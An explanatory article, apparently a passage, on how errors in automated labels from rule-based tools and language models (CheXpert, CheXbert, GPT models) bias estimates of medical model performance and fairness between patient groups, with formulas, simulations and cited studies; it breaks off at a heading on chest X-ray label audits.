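# Automated labels as a gold standard: how errors in machine-made medical labels distort results for patient groups

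## How machine-made labels come to be treated as the truth

An automated label is a value, such as "pneumonia present", that software assigns to a medical record based on a doctor's radiology report or clinical note. The software, called a labeler, can be anything from a list of keyword rules to a large language model. Researchers use automated labels to train downstream models, such as those that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, because software can label far more records than doctors could by hand. Many researchers also test their models on automated labels, which then serve as the reference standard (or gold standard), the set of answers used to judge whether a model's output is right or wrong.

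Errors in automated labels can mislead anyone comparing how well a model works for women and men, old and young patients, or different ethnic groups, because the labels are treated as correct in such comparisons. If a labeler errs more often for one group, or if a disease is more common in one group, the comparison can show a gap that does not exist or miss a real one. Much of the evidence comes from chest X-rays, because much of the research on them relies on a few public datasets with automated labels.

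### From the patient to a row in a dataset

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) reproduces a report from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The hospital had X-rayed a patient with a fever and a history of Hodgkin's lymphoma to look for pneumonia. The radiologist ended the report with "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia" (consolidation is lung tissue filled with fluid). The automated labeler marked the study positive for pneumonia. Anyone who uses that label to train or test a model is counting an X-ray without signs of pneumonia as a case of pneumonia.

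In this case the labeler failed, but errors can also enter the record before labeling. An X-ray shows only part of a patient's condition, and doctors diagnose pneumonia from symptoms and tests as well as images. The radiologist then writes the report for the treating doctor and leaves out what that doctor does not need. For instance, radiologists often do not mention an enlarged heart on intensive care films unless something has changed.

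The labeler may also process only part of the text. For the 83.2% of MIMIC-CXR reports that had an "impression", a short summary, it used that section alone, so it skipped anything the radiologist mentioned only in the longer "findings" section. The dataset's users then convert the labeler's output to yes or no and apply each study's label to all of its images, including views that do not show the finding.

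These errors arise when the report doesn't match the patient's condition or the label doesn't match the report. A better labeler can reduce only the mismatch between label and report, as Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*.

Labels taken from a radiology report can differ widely from labels taken from the image, even when radiologists assign both. *VisualCheXbert* (Jain, Smit and colleagues, 2021) compared two sets of labels for 500 chest X-ray studies. One set came from the majority vote of five radiologists who read the images, and the other from another radiologist who read only the report impressions. The average F1 score (defined below), on which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how uncertain labels were counted. In 101 studies, the image label was positive for an enlarged heart and the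 report label was negative. For fluid around the lungs, the largest disagreement was in the opposite direction, with 65 studies positive by report and negative by image. This was partly because the reporting radiologists had earlier films and described "decreased" or "trace residual" fluid that a reader with only one image would not mark as present. Some of the disagreement arose because the report reader was told to mark only the most specific finding, but software that extracted every report's findings perfectly would still reproduce the rest.

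### Why hand labeling gave way, and to which datasets

Machine-made labels come to be treated as the truth mostly because expert labels are expensive. Shetty, Goldman and Filkov (2026) estimate in *RadAnnotate* that detailed expert annotation takes one to three minutes per chest X-ray report, or 800 to 2,500 hours for 50,000 reports. At that pace, the 227,827 studies in MIMIC-CXR would take roughly 3,800 to 11,400 hours. Simple yes-or-no labels should go faster than the word-by-word marking behind this estimate, but radiologists' time is expensive either way. Hand labeling is now mainly limited to small sets that researchers use to check a labeler or a model.

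Two datasets matter most for what follows. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) released *CheXpert*, with 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. CheXpert is also the name of the labeler they wrote for it, which covers 14 categories: 12 abnormalities, "Support Devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "No Finding". *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of MIMIC-CXR that comes with labels. This version has 377,110 images, labeled by the CheXpert labeler and by NegBio, an older rule-based tool.

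### How the labelers work

Take an invented sentence with one negation and one hedge: "No pleural effusion, but cannot exclude early pneumonia." (A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.)

**Keyword and negation rules.** The CheXpert labeler works in three stages. It first searches the text for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, and here it finds "pleural effusion" and "pneumonia". It then classifies each mention using rules based on the sentence's grammar. It applies a set of rules for hedges, then rules for negations, then a second set for hedges, and marks a mention as positive if no rule matches. In the example, "no" makes the effusion negative, and "cannot exclude" makes the pneumonia uncertain. If the negation rules had come first, a rule for "exclude" would have made the pneumonia negative. In the last stage, the labeler combines all mentions of a finding into one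 label, which is positive if any mention is positive, uncertain if none is positive but at least one is uncertain, and negative if all are negative. A finding that the report never mentions stays blank.

Labeling rules fail when a report uses wording they don't cover. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *CheXbert* that no rule matched the phrase "cannot be entirely excluded". Mentions that match no rule count as positive, so a finding the radiologist was unsure about is labeled as present. The rules probably mislabeled the lymphoma patient's report in a similar way, by applying the "no" to "consolidation" and nothing to "pneumonia".

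Users of the labels must decide how to count "uncertain". In CheXpert's training data, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are uncertain, so the apparent frequency of pneumonia is 2.4% if uncertain counts as no and 10.8% if it counts as yes. Irvin and colleagues trained models using five ways of handling the uncertain labels and found no single best one. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, counting uncertain as yes gave an AUC of 0.858, against 0.811 for counting it as no. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually mean that it is there. For consolidation, counting uncertain as no gave the higher AUC, 0.932 against 0.899, though that difference could be due to chance.

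A less obvious problem is that blank labels get treated as negatives. Among 190,460 CheXpert reports, the labeler marked pneumonia negative in 1,851 and left it blank in 168,055. When a user converts every label to yes or no, about nine in ten "no pneumonia" labels mean only that the report didn't mention pneumonia.

**Trained text classifiers.** CheXbert replaces the rules with BERT, a neural network that has learned patterns of language from large amounts of text. Smit and colleagues started with a version trained on biomedical abstracts and clinical notes, then trained it on the CheXpert labeler's output and finally on about 1,000 reports that radiologists had labeled. To vary the phrasing, they added copies of those reports that software had translated into German and back. The classifier takes in the whole text and outputs positive, negative, uncertain or blank for each finding. The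 right output for the invented sentence is the one the rules give, but a classifier does not depend on a listed phrase. An early version, trained only on the rules' output, correctly labeled "cannot be entirely excluded" as uncertain. However, it mistook "acute and/or chronic pulmonary edema" for a hedge, a phrase the rules had labeled correctly. On reports from MIMIC-CXR, the finished CheXbert reached an average F1 of 0.798, compared with 0.743 for the rules and 0.805 for a second radiologist.

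**Prompted large language models** follow instructions written in ordinary language. *GreenRFM* (2026) includes a prompt for CT reports that lists 18 findings, each to be labeled 1 if it is explicitly present, 0 if the report rules it out, and −1 if the report is ambiguous or uncertain about it or doesn't mention it. If pneumonia and pneumothorax (air around the lung) were added to the list, the invented sentence should produce 0 for effusion and −1 for both pneumonia, which it describes as uncertain, and pneumothorax, which it doesn't mention. The prompt therefore gives uncertain and unmentioned findings the same label, whereas the CheXpert labeler separates them. Language models also still have difficulty with hedged wording. In *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, GPT-4o labeled reports on collarbone, elbow and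 thumb X-rays with 98.1% to 99.0% accuracy, but found only some of the cases that human readers had marked as uncertain.

### Measuring a labeler, and an early warning

The standard measures come from a table of four counts. Johnson and colleagues had a radiologist label 687 MIMIC-CXR reports by hand, and the counts below follow from their published rates for "No Finding". A "positive" here is a report with nothing abnormal in it.

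| | Radiologist: no finding | Radiologist: some finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler: "No Finding" | 26 | 42 | 68 |
| Labeler: blank | 4 | 615 | 619 |
| Total | 30 | 657 | 687 |

- **Sensitivity** (or recall) is the share of true cases that the labeler marks positive: 26/30, or 86.7%.
- **Specificity** is the share of true non-cases that it marks negative: 615/657, or 93.6%.
- **Positive predictive value** (PPV, or precision) is the share of positive marks that are correct: 26/68, or 38.2%.
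- **Prevalence** is the share of records that truly have the condition: 30/687, or 4.4%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV), which here gives 0.531.

The labeler matches the radiologist on 93% of these reports, but most of its "No Finding" labels are wrong. This is in large part because Johnson and colleagues chose the 687 reports to include plenty of disease, so few were normal. If 30% of the reports were normal, about 85% of the "No Finding" labels would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

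The first clear sign of trouble came from the "No Finding" label. In 2019 Irvin and colleagues reported an F1 of 76.9% for it on Stanford reports, the lowest of their 14 categories for detecting mentions. In 2020 Smit and colleagues found that the same labeler scored 54.3% on MIMIC-CXR, though that figure is imprecise because it rests on few normal reports. Zhang and colleagues, who cited both scores as surprisingly poor, then had a radiologist check 1,200 MIMIC-CXR reports labeled "No Finding", and the label was correct for only 64.1% of them. The category is prone to error because the labeler assigns it when it has found no abnormality, so missing a single phrase can lead it to label a sick patient's report as normal.

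### What labelers researchers use now

All three kinds are in use. *Who labels best?*, a 2026 comparison on CT reports, notes that many institutions still rely on rules or manual chart review. Others are switching to language models. In *RadPRISM* (2026), a hospital used an open model running on its own computers to label its German chest X-ray reports, and three residents checked 200 of the results. Yamagishi (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to recheck the labels of a public chest CT dataset. The new labels agreed with the original ones 96.4% of the time. Radiologists reviewed 97 disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. This suggests that the newer labeler is better, though it was still wrong in about a quarter of the disagreements reviewed.

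Clinical notes are longer and messier than radiology reports, and scores on them are lower. In the broadest test so far, *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), tested 46 language models on 380 notes from two hospitals, asking about each of 29 conditions in a separate question. The best F1 was 72.5%, from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that a hospital can run itself. It found 75.6% of the conditions, and 69.7% of its positive answers were correct. GPT-4's F1 was almost as high, at 70.3%, but it found only 60.9% of the conditions, and 83.1% of its positive answers were correct. Two labelers with nearly the same F1 can therefore distort a dataset in opposite directions, one by adding cases and the other by losing them.

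Results also varied by condition. The GPT and Claude models averaged about 93% on hypertension and about 77% on drug abuse, while the open models averaged below 20% on drug abuse, a condition with only nine cases in the sample. The benchmark probably understates what current labelers can do, since its models are several generations old. Its reference labels may also contain errors, because a medical student labeled one hospital's notes and a first-year resident labeled the other's, with no overlap to measure their agreement. The benchmark gives no scores by age, sex or ethnicity.

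### Kinds of label noise

Label noise is any difference between the recorded label and the true state. Its effect depends on its pattern. Here, Y is the true state, L is the label and G is the patient's group.

- With **random noise**, every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever Y and G are.
- With **class-dependent noise**, the chance depends on Y. The table above is an example: the labeler got 13.3% of the normal reports wrong (4 of 30) and 6.4% of the abnormal ones (42 of 657).
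- With **group-dependent noise**, the chance depends on G even among patients with the same Y. In symbols, P(L = 1 | Y, G = a) differs from P(L = 1 | Y, G = b). This is differential error.

An overall F1 score does not show whether a labeler's errors are spread evenly across patient groups. A labeler could score 0.80 with the same error rates for all ages, or with very good labels for younger patients and poor labels for older ones. Zhang and colleagues found that "No Finding" labels were least reliable for patients over 80.

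### Training labels and test labels

Wrong labels harm training and testing in different ways. In training, a model sees many thousands of examples, so scattered errors can partly cancel out, but the model will tend to learn any error that follows a pattern. In testing, each error directly affects the score. A model that correctly classifies the lymphoma patient's X-ray as free of pneumonia loses a point, while a model that has learned to repeat the labeler's mistakes gains one. The score a model gets when automated labels stand in for the truth is its apparent performance.

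The early version of CheXbert reached an F1 of 0.977 on unseen reports when scored against labels from the rule-based CheXpert labeler, and 0.755 when scored against a radiologist's labels. The radiologist labeled reports from another hospital, which may explain part of the drop. But the CheXpert labeler itself scored a similar 0.743 on those reports, so the classifier had mostly learned to imitate its rules.

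Adding a second labeler as a check does not solve this. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) kept only reports that two automated labelers interpreted similarly. It cautions that this agreement does not make the labels clinical ground truth, because neither labeler had been compared with clinicians and one was instructed to follow the other's conventions.

In 2019, Irvin and colleagues called it problematic to compare models on ChestX-ray14, an older NIH dataset, because software had produced its test labels. For testing on CheXpert, they supplied 500 studies labeled by radiologists. Only 62 of those are "No Finding" cases, which leaves few patients per group for a researcher comparing four age bands or several ethnic groups. The large automatically labeled sets have more patients, and researchers keep using them. In *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in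 chest radiograph classification*, Tayebi Arasteh, Shaigan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29,318 CheXpert and 43,793 MIMIC-CXR images with rule-based labels, and counted both "uncertain" and "not mentioned" as no. Zhang and colleagues, who studied fairness between patient groups, also scored their models against the CheXpert labeler's output before they audited that output.

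## Theory and simulation: how label errors distort results for patient groups

The gap between a model's apparent and true performance depends on the disease's prevalence, the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, and whether the model and the labeler make mistakes on the same patients. All of these can differ between patient groups.

In the formulas below, p is the prevalence in a group, Se and Sp are the labeler's sensitivity and specificity in that group, and s and t are the true sensitivity and specificity of the model under test. Examples without a named source are invented.

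### Apparent prevalence

Apparent prevalence is the share of a group that the labeler marks positive. It consists of the true cases that the labeler finds and the non-cases that it marks positive by mistake:

apparent prevalence = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Suppose a labeler has a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in two groups of 1,000 patients each. The disease affects 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

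| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 300 |
| True cases labeled positive | 95 | 285 |
| Non-cases labeled positive | 45 | 35 |
| All positive labels | 140 | 320 |
| Apparent prevalence | 14% | 32% |
| Labeler's PPV | 67.9% | 89.1% |

The disease is three times as common in Group B, but the labels make it look only 2.3 times as common. The labels overstate its prevalence in both groups, but by much more in Group A, which has more healthy patients to mislabel and fewer cases to miss. The error can be very large for rare conditions. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, calculated that labels with 82% sensitivity and specificity make a condition with 1% prevalence look more than 18 times as common as it is. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, false positives and missed cases cancel out at 50% prevalence, and at higher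 prevalence the labels understate the disease.

Differential error distorts the comparison between groups even when their true prevalence is the same. If 20% of both groups have the disease, and the labeler finds 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other with no false positives, the apparent prevalences are 18% and 12%.

The formula can also be written as p·Se/PPV, so it is easy to apply to published scores. By this formula, for the clinical notes on which Mukherjee and colleagues tested language models, Llama 3.3 70B's labels would overstate the number of conditions by about 8%, and GPT-4's would understate it by about 27%.

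### False gaps

A perfect model marks a patient positive exactly when the patient has the disease. In Group A it agrees with 95 of the 140 positive labels, so its apparent sensitivity is 68%. In Group B it agrees with 285 of 320, or 89%. These figures equal the labeler's PPV, because a perfect model confirms only the positive labels that are correct:

PPV = p·Se / [p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)]

The model misses no cases in either group, and the labeler is equally accurate in both. An auditor would nevertheless conclude that the model misses almost a third of the cases in Group A and about a ninth in Group B. This 21-point gap comes entirely from the difference in prevalence.

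A perfect model's apparent specificity equals the labeler's negative predictive value (NPV), the share of negative labels that are correct. This is 99.4% in Group A and 97.8% in Group B, a small gap in the opposite direction. The model's apparent precision, the share of its positive calls that are also labeled positive, equals the labeler's sensitivity, which is 95% in both groups. The same audit can therefore show a large gap or none, depending on the measure.

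**Imperfect models.** Real models make mistakes of their own. The simplest assumption is that these are independent of the labeler's mistakes given the truth. In other words, the model is just as likely to detect a case that the labeler missed as one that it found, and just as likely to raise a false alarm on a healthy patient with a correct label as on one with a wrong label. Among patients labeled positive, a share PPV are true cases, and the model flags a share s of them. The rest are healthy, and the model flags a share 1 − t of those. Adding the two gives the apparent sensitivity, and the same steps for negative labels give the apparent specificity:

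apparent sensitivity = PPV·s + (1 − PPV)(1 − t)

apparent specificity = NPV·t + (1 − NPV)(1 − s)

Foody works through an example of 1,000 cases with a prevalence of 10%. The model's true sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and the labels' are both 90%. The labels mark 180 cases positive, of which 90 are truly positive and 90 are truly negative. The model flags 72 of the true positives and 18 of the true negatives in this group, so it agrees with 90 of the 180 positive labels, and its apparent sensitivity is 50%. Its apparent specificity barely changes, at 79%. In a group with 30% prevalence, the same model and labels give an apparent sensitivity of 68%.

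If the labeler and the model are each equally accurate in both groups, the false gap in sensitivity equals the difference in the labeler's PPV between the groups multiplied by s + t − 1, where s and t are the model's sensitivity and specificity. The gap therefore grows as the model improves, from zero for a model that guesses at random to its maximum for a perfect model. For Groups A and B, a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% would show a false gap of 13 points, compared with 21 for a perfect model.

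Researchers often compare chest X-ray models by AUC, which is not immune either. In a random pair of patients, one labeled positive and one labeled negative, sometimes both labels are right, sometimes both are wrong, which reverses the comparison, and sometimes the two patients have the same true state, which makes the comparison a coin toss. Under the same independence assumption, this works out to:

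apparent AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5)(PPV + NPV − 1)

A model with a true AUC of 0.90 in both groups would score 0.77 in Group A and 0.85 in Group B.

Independent errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose a model has a specificity of 95% in both groups but finds every case in Group A and only 77% of the cases in Group B. Its apparent sensitivity is about 69% in both groups, because a larger share of the positive labels are wrong in Group A, which offsets the model's better performance there.

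In *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) used simulations to examine how label errors affect tests of diagnostic models. They generated 10,000 synthetic cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and separately varied the labeler's sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100%. The tested models had a true sensitivity and specificity of 90% to 100%. For each condition, the team calculated the best and worst possible apparent scores and ran 5,000 random trials in which the model and the labeler made errors independently.

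A perfect model's apparent sensitivity fell to about 53% when prevalence was 10% and the labeler found every case but had a specificity of 90%. Among 10,000 patients, the labels would include 1,000 true positives and 900 false positives, so the apparent sensitivity would be 1,000/1,900, or 52.6%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the 53% figure for a specificity of 95%. The results section gives it for 90%, and the formula yields about 69% at 95%. At 90% prevalence, apparent specificity instead fell to about 53% when the labeler's sensitivity was 90%.

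The simulation also showed when an accurate result becomes impossible for a model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95%. At 10% prevalence, the best possible apparent sensitivity was below 95% once the labeler's specificity fell below 95%. Among 10,000 patients, for example, a labeler with 94% specificity marks 540 of the 9,000 healthy patients positive, while the model flags only 450 of the 9,000. Even if those 450 are all among the 540, the other 90 count as missed cases.

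Chavoshi and colleagues' results for different prevalences can be read as results for patient groups, although they did not simulate groups. With labels that are 90% sensitive and 90% specific, a perfect model appears to have a sensitivity of 50% when prevalence is 10%, and 79% when it is 30%. They recommend prompting the labeler to favor specificity when the finding is rare, because raising its specificity from 90% to 100% narrowed the range of possible sensitivity scores by up to 24 percentage points. The same increase in the labeler's sensitivity narrowed the range by at most 6.

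A labeler that misses more cases in one group than in another can make a perfect model appear to raise more false alarms in that group. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 patients, 200 of them true cases, and the labeler finds 90% of the cases in the first group and 60% in the second, with no false positives. It labels 20 sick patients as healthy in the first group and 80 in the second. A perfect model flags all of them, and each counts as a false alarm when scored against the labels. The model's apparent false alarm rate is 2.4% in the first group (20 of 820) and 9.1% in the second (80 of 880). *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) makes the same point about groups that doctors underdiagnose: a fair model should show a gap on such data, because it correctly classifies the mislabeled images.

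Such gaps also occur outside simulations. Mishra and Gorana (2021), in *Who Decides if AI is Fair?*, found that speech recognition systems in India differed in accuracy between urban and rural speakers, and that the difference disappeared after they cleaned the labels.

Trying to close an apparent performance gap between groups can make a model less accurate. In *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, Wang, Liu and Levy (2020) flipped 30% of women's labels in a census dataset on income. They then trained two models on the resulting labels, one without constraints and one required to have equal sensitivity for women and men. The constraint lowered accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels had not been changed.

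The formulas describe averages over many patients, and in small groups chance adds to the error. If Group A had 400 patients, about 56 would have positive labels, and the perfect model's apparent sensitivity could easily fall between 56% and 80%. In *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) flipped up to 30% of test labels at random in several non-medical datasets. They measured how much this changed each group's calibration error, the difference between a model's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies. In every dataset it changed more for the smallest group than for the largest, although the labels of both were equally likely to be flipped.

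### Hidden gaps

The results so far depend on the model and the labeler making separate mistakes. If the model has learned to repeat the labeler's mistakes, the bias reverses and the model looks better than it is.

In the extreme case, the model's output always matches the automated label, so its apparent sensitivity and specificity are 100% in every group. But if the labeler finds 90% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other, so does the model. With 200 true cases in each group, the model misses 20 in the first and 80 in the second, and a test on the automated labels doesn't show this difference.

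Partial overlap can have a large effect too. In Foody's example, the model with 80% sensitivity scored 50% when its errors were independent of those in the labels. Foody then assumed that the model shared all of the labeler's errors, while its true sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80%. The labels again mark 90 true cases and 90 non-cases positive, but the model now flags all 90 of those non-cases and 80 of the true cases. It agrees with 170 of the 180 positive labels, for an apparent sensitivity of 94%. The model and the labeler have the same error rates in both versions, so it is impossible to tell from these rates alone whether the apparent score is too high or too low.

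Wang and colleagues offer a formula for the hidden gap. They start from this equation, in which the apparent false alarm rate is the share of patients labeled negative whom the model flags:

true sensitivity = Se × apparent sensitivity + (1 − Se) × apparent false alarm rate

If both apparent rates are the same in two groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives:

true gap in sensitivity = (apparent sensitivity − apparent false alarm rate) × difference in Se

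The hidden gap is larger when the model appears to perform better. It is (1 − 0) × (0.90 − 0.60), or 30 points, for the model that copies its labels, and 22.5 points for a model with an apparent sensitivity of 85% and an apparent false alarm rate of 10%.

This formula assumes that the model's output is related to the truth only through the label. That holds for a model that reproduces the labeler's output, but not for one that detects the disease itself. For the perfect model in Group A, the formula would give a true sensitivity of 64% instead of 100%. Most real models probably fall between these extremes.

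A model can learn a labeler's mistakes only if something in the model's input predicts them. An image model isn't given the report, so it can't learn that the labeler misread a typo or an unusual phrase. But if radiologists tend to describe small effusions in words that the labeler misreads, small effusions will usually have negative labels, and the model will learn to treat them as normal.

Overlap is especially likely when the labels come from a model similar to the one under test. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, tested a model that outlines bones and discs on MRI scans of the neck. Its outlines scored 0.897 against the experts' outlines and 0.973 against those of a second model trained on some of the same expert labels. Switching from the experts' outlines to the second model's shrank the gap between age groups from 2.7 points to 0.6, but only the smaller gap was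 statistically significant, because scores varied much less within each group.

The apparent gap between groups can shrink while the true gap grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that when researchers corrupted more of the labels in a set of face images, the apparent gap fell from 11.4 to 10.0 points, while the true gap rose from 5.5 to 17.0.

**Bounds when the overlap is unknown.** In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) derived limits that hold however the errors overlap. They studied criminal justice, where risk tools are supposed to predict new offenses but the records show only new arrests. An offense without an arrest is like a case the labeler missed.

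Their method also applies to medical labels. Suppose a labeler correctly marks 120 patients in a group as positive but misses another 80. A model flags 100 of the 120, for an apparent sensitivity of 83%, and also flags 100 patients with negative labels. If those 100 include all 80 missed cases, the model has found 180 of 200 cases, and its true sensitivity is 90%. If they include none, its true sensitivity is 50%. Suppose a second group has accurate labels and the model's sensitivity there is also 83%. The model looks fair, but its true sensitivity in the first group could be anywhere from 33 points lower than in the second to 7 points higher.

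The true value is higher than the apparent one only if the model finds the missed cases more often than the recorded ones. Fogliato and colleagues consider this unlikely in their setting. In medicine, the direction of the error depends on why the labeler misses cases. If it misses them only because of how the report is worded, the model should find them about as often as the recorded ones, and the apparent 83% is about right. If the labeler tends to miss mild disease, the true value is probably lower.

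### Training on missed cases

Label errors also change what a model learns. Suppose that, judging by the image, a patient has a probability r of having the disease. A model trained on automated labels learns to predict the probability of a positive label instead. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a general formula for how the two are related. For a labeler with fixed error rates, it becomes:

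probability of a positive label = Se·r + (1 − Sp)(1 − r)

If the labeler never produces false positives, the predicted probability is Se·r. A model that calls a patient positive when this probability exceeds 0.5 is therefore applying a cutoff of 0.5/Se to the true risk. The cutoff is 0.56 when label sensitivity is 90% and 0.83 when it is 60%. A patient with a true risk of 0.70 would have a predicted probability of 0.63 in the first case and be called positive, but 0.42 in the second and be called negative. If the labeler finds half of the cases or fewer, the predicted probability never exceeds 0.5, so the model calls no one positive.

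False positives have the opposite effect. If the labeler finds every case but has a specificity of 90%, the cutoff drops to 0.44. When errors are equally likely in both directions, a cutoff of 0.5 stays the same, but other cutoffs shift. This matters because doctors may want to follow up on patients whose risk is well below 50%. If 10% of positive cases and 10% of negative cases are mislabeled, a patient with no risk still has a 10% chance of a positive label, so a cutoff of 0.1 would flag everyone with any risk.

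Fixed error rates leave the order of patients within a group unchanged as long as sensitivity plus specificity is greater than 1. A model trained on such labels can therefore have a good AUC in each group and still use the wrong cutoffs. Ranking both groups together can put patients in the wrong order. If label sensitivity is 90% in the first group and 60% in the second, a first-group patient with a true risk of 0.50 gets a score of 0.45 and ranks above a second-group patient with a true risk of 0.70, who gets 0.42. Since the order within each group is right, adjusting the cutoff can restore the correct decisions, as *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) shows for noise that does not depend on the input. This requires knowing the labeler's error rates in each group.

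These cutoffs apply when the model has enough data and flexibility to learn the label probabilities accurately, and when the labeler's errors depend only on the patient's true state and group, not on anything else in the image. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, or it cannot learn a separate cutoff for each.

*The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) analyses both extremes of this last condition. A model's prediction is in effect an average of what it would predict for each group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. If the image reveals the group, nearly all the weight falls on the patient's own group, and only the group with the missed cases is harmed. If the image reveals nothing about the group, every patient gets the same average.

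If two groups of the same size differ only in label sensitivity, 90% in one and 60% in the other, and the model cannot distinguish them, the average label sensitivity is 75% and the cutoff on true risk is 0.67 for everyone. If the group with the poorer labels makes up only a tenth of the patients, the cutoff is 0.57. In either case, patients in both groups go undiagnosed because of label errors made mostly in one. Comparing the groups doesn't reveal the problem, because performance falls in both.

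Chest X-rays are close to the first extreme. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize patients' age group, race and sex from the images, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. The AUC for recognizing sex from photographs of the retina was only 0.64. Models can also detect where a scan was made, because each location's scanners leave their own marks on the images. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) describes a case in which a language model labels reports less accurately in some languages than in others. A model trained on these labels can learn to associate the scanner marks with label quality and perform differently from one location to another.

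**Whether a test would reveal the harm** depends on which cases the labeler misses. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with clear signs of disease and a true risk of 90%, 100 with faint signs and a true risk of 70%, and 800 healthy people. Each group then has 160 true cases. In the first group, the labeler finds 90% of the cases, and the trained model flags everyone with clear or faint signs, so it finds all 160. In the second group, the labeler finds a random 60% of the cases. The model's predicted probability is 0.54 for patients with clear signs and 0.42 for those with faint signs, so it flags only the patients with clear signs and finds 90 of the 160 cases, or 56%.

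A test on automated labels would show this gap correctly. The labeler marks as positive 54 patients with clear signs and 42 with faint signs, and the model flags 54 of those 96, again 56%. Now suppose that in the second group the labeler finds every case with clear signs and misses every case with faint signs. The model still finds 90 of the 160 cases, but the test set now has only 90 positive labels and the model flags all of them, so its apparent sensitivity is 100%.

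Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same distinction more generally. Label errors that occur completely at random within a group can make a model look worse than it is, even if it has learned the right boundary between sick and healthy. Systematic errors can shift that boundary, and the shift cannot be detected if the test labels contain the same errors. Petersen, Holm and colleagues conclude that equal test scores are neither necessary nor sufficient for equal performance.

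Doctors' testing decisions, as well as software, can cause missed cases. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) simulates doctors who test one group less often than another, so that some sick patients are recorded as healthy. The resulting gap in model performance was large when the undertested group was at higher risk, because that group had more cases to miss.

### Bias in estimates of group differences

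Researchers also use automated labels to study patients directly, for example to find out whether a side effect is more common in one group than in another. They usually do this with a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with several explanatory variables, such as treatment, age and sex.

Yang and Wang (2026) state in *Benchmark Illusion* that when automated labels are the outcome in a linear regression, the estimates are unbiased only if the labeling error averages zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. The labeling error is the label minus the truth, so it is +1 for a false positive, −1 for a missed case and 0 for a correct label. In a study with treatment, sex and age as explanatory variables, false positives and missed cases would have to cancel out among treated women of 40, untreated men of 70 and every other such group. If the error instead averaged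 the same nonzero amount in every group, the overall level would be wrong, but the estimated differences between groups would still be right.

Equal error rates do not satisfy this condition. The average error within a group is the apparent prevalence minus the true prevalence. The labeler had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% in both groups, but the average error is +4 points in Group A and +2 points in Group B. A regression on the labels would therefore estimate the difference between the groups as 18 points instead of 20.

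Differential error can do much more damage, even when the labeler is more accurate overall. Yang and Wang simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a labeler read clinical notes to find side effects of an antibiotic. The true effect of the drug, measured on the log-odds scale, was 1.0, meaning that it multiplied the odds of a side effect by 2.7. They compared three labelers:

| Labeler's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect | Odds multiplied by |
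|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of cases among treated patients, 1% among untreated | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of cases among treated patients, 30% among untreated | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The least accurate labeler gave the estimate closest to the drug's true risk. The other two were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look much more dangerous. The same kind of distortion would occur in a comparison of patient groups if the labeler missed more cases in one group than in another.

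Yang and Wang then reanalyzed a published trial of a reading program for schoolchildren to test how much the choice of labeler matters in practice. The estimated effect of the program was 0.44 when human graders scored the children's essays, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 when eight language models scored the same essays. The model that agreed most closely with the human graders did not produce the estimate closest to 0.44.

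## Label audits: automated labels compared with human readings, by patient group

Whether real datasets contain distortions like these depends on how much labelers' error rates differ between patient groups. Researchers can audit a labeler by having people read some of the same reports or notes, then comparing the two sets of labels for each group. Few teams have published such audits, and most of those cover chest X-ray reports or notes about drug use. The audits also measure errors in different ways, so the same labeler could pass one and fail another.

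### Chest X-ray reports

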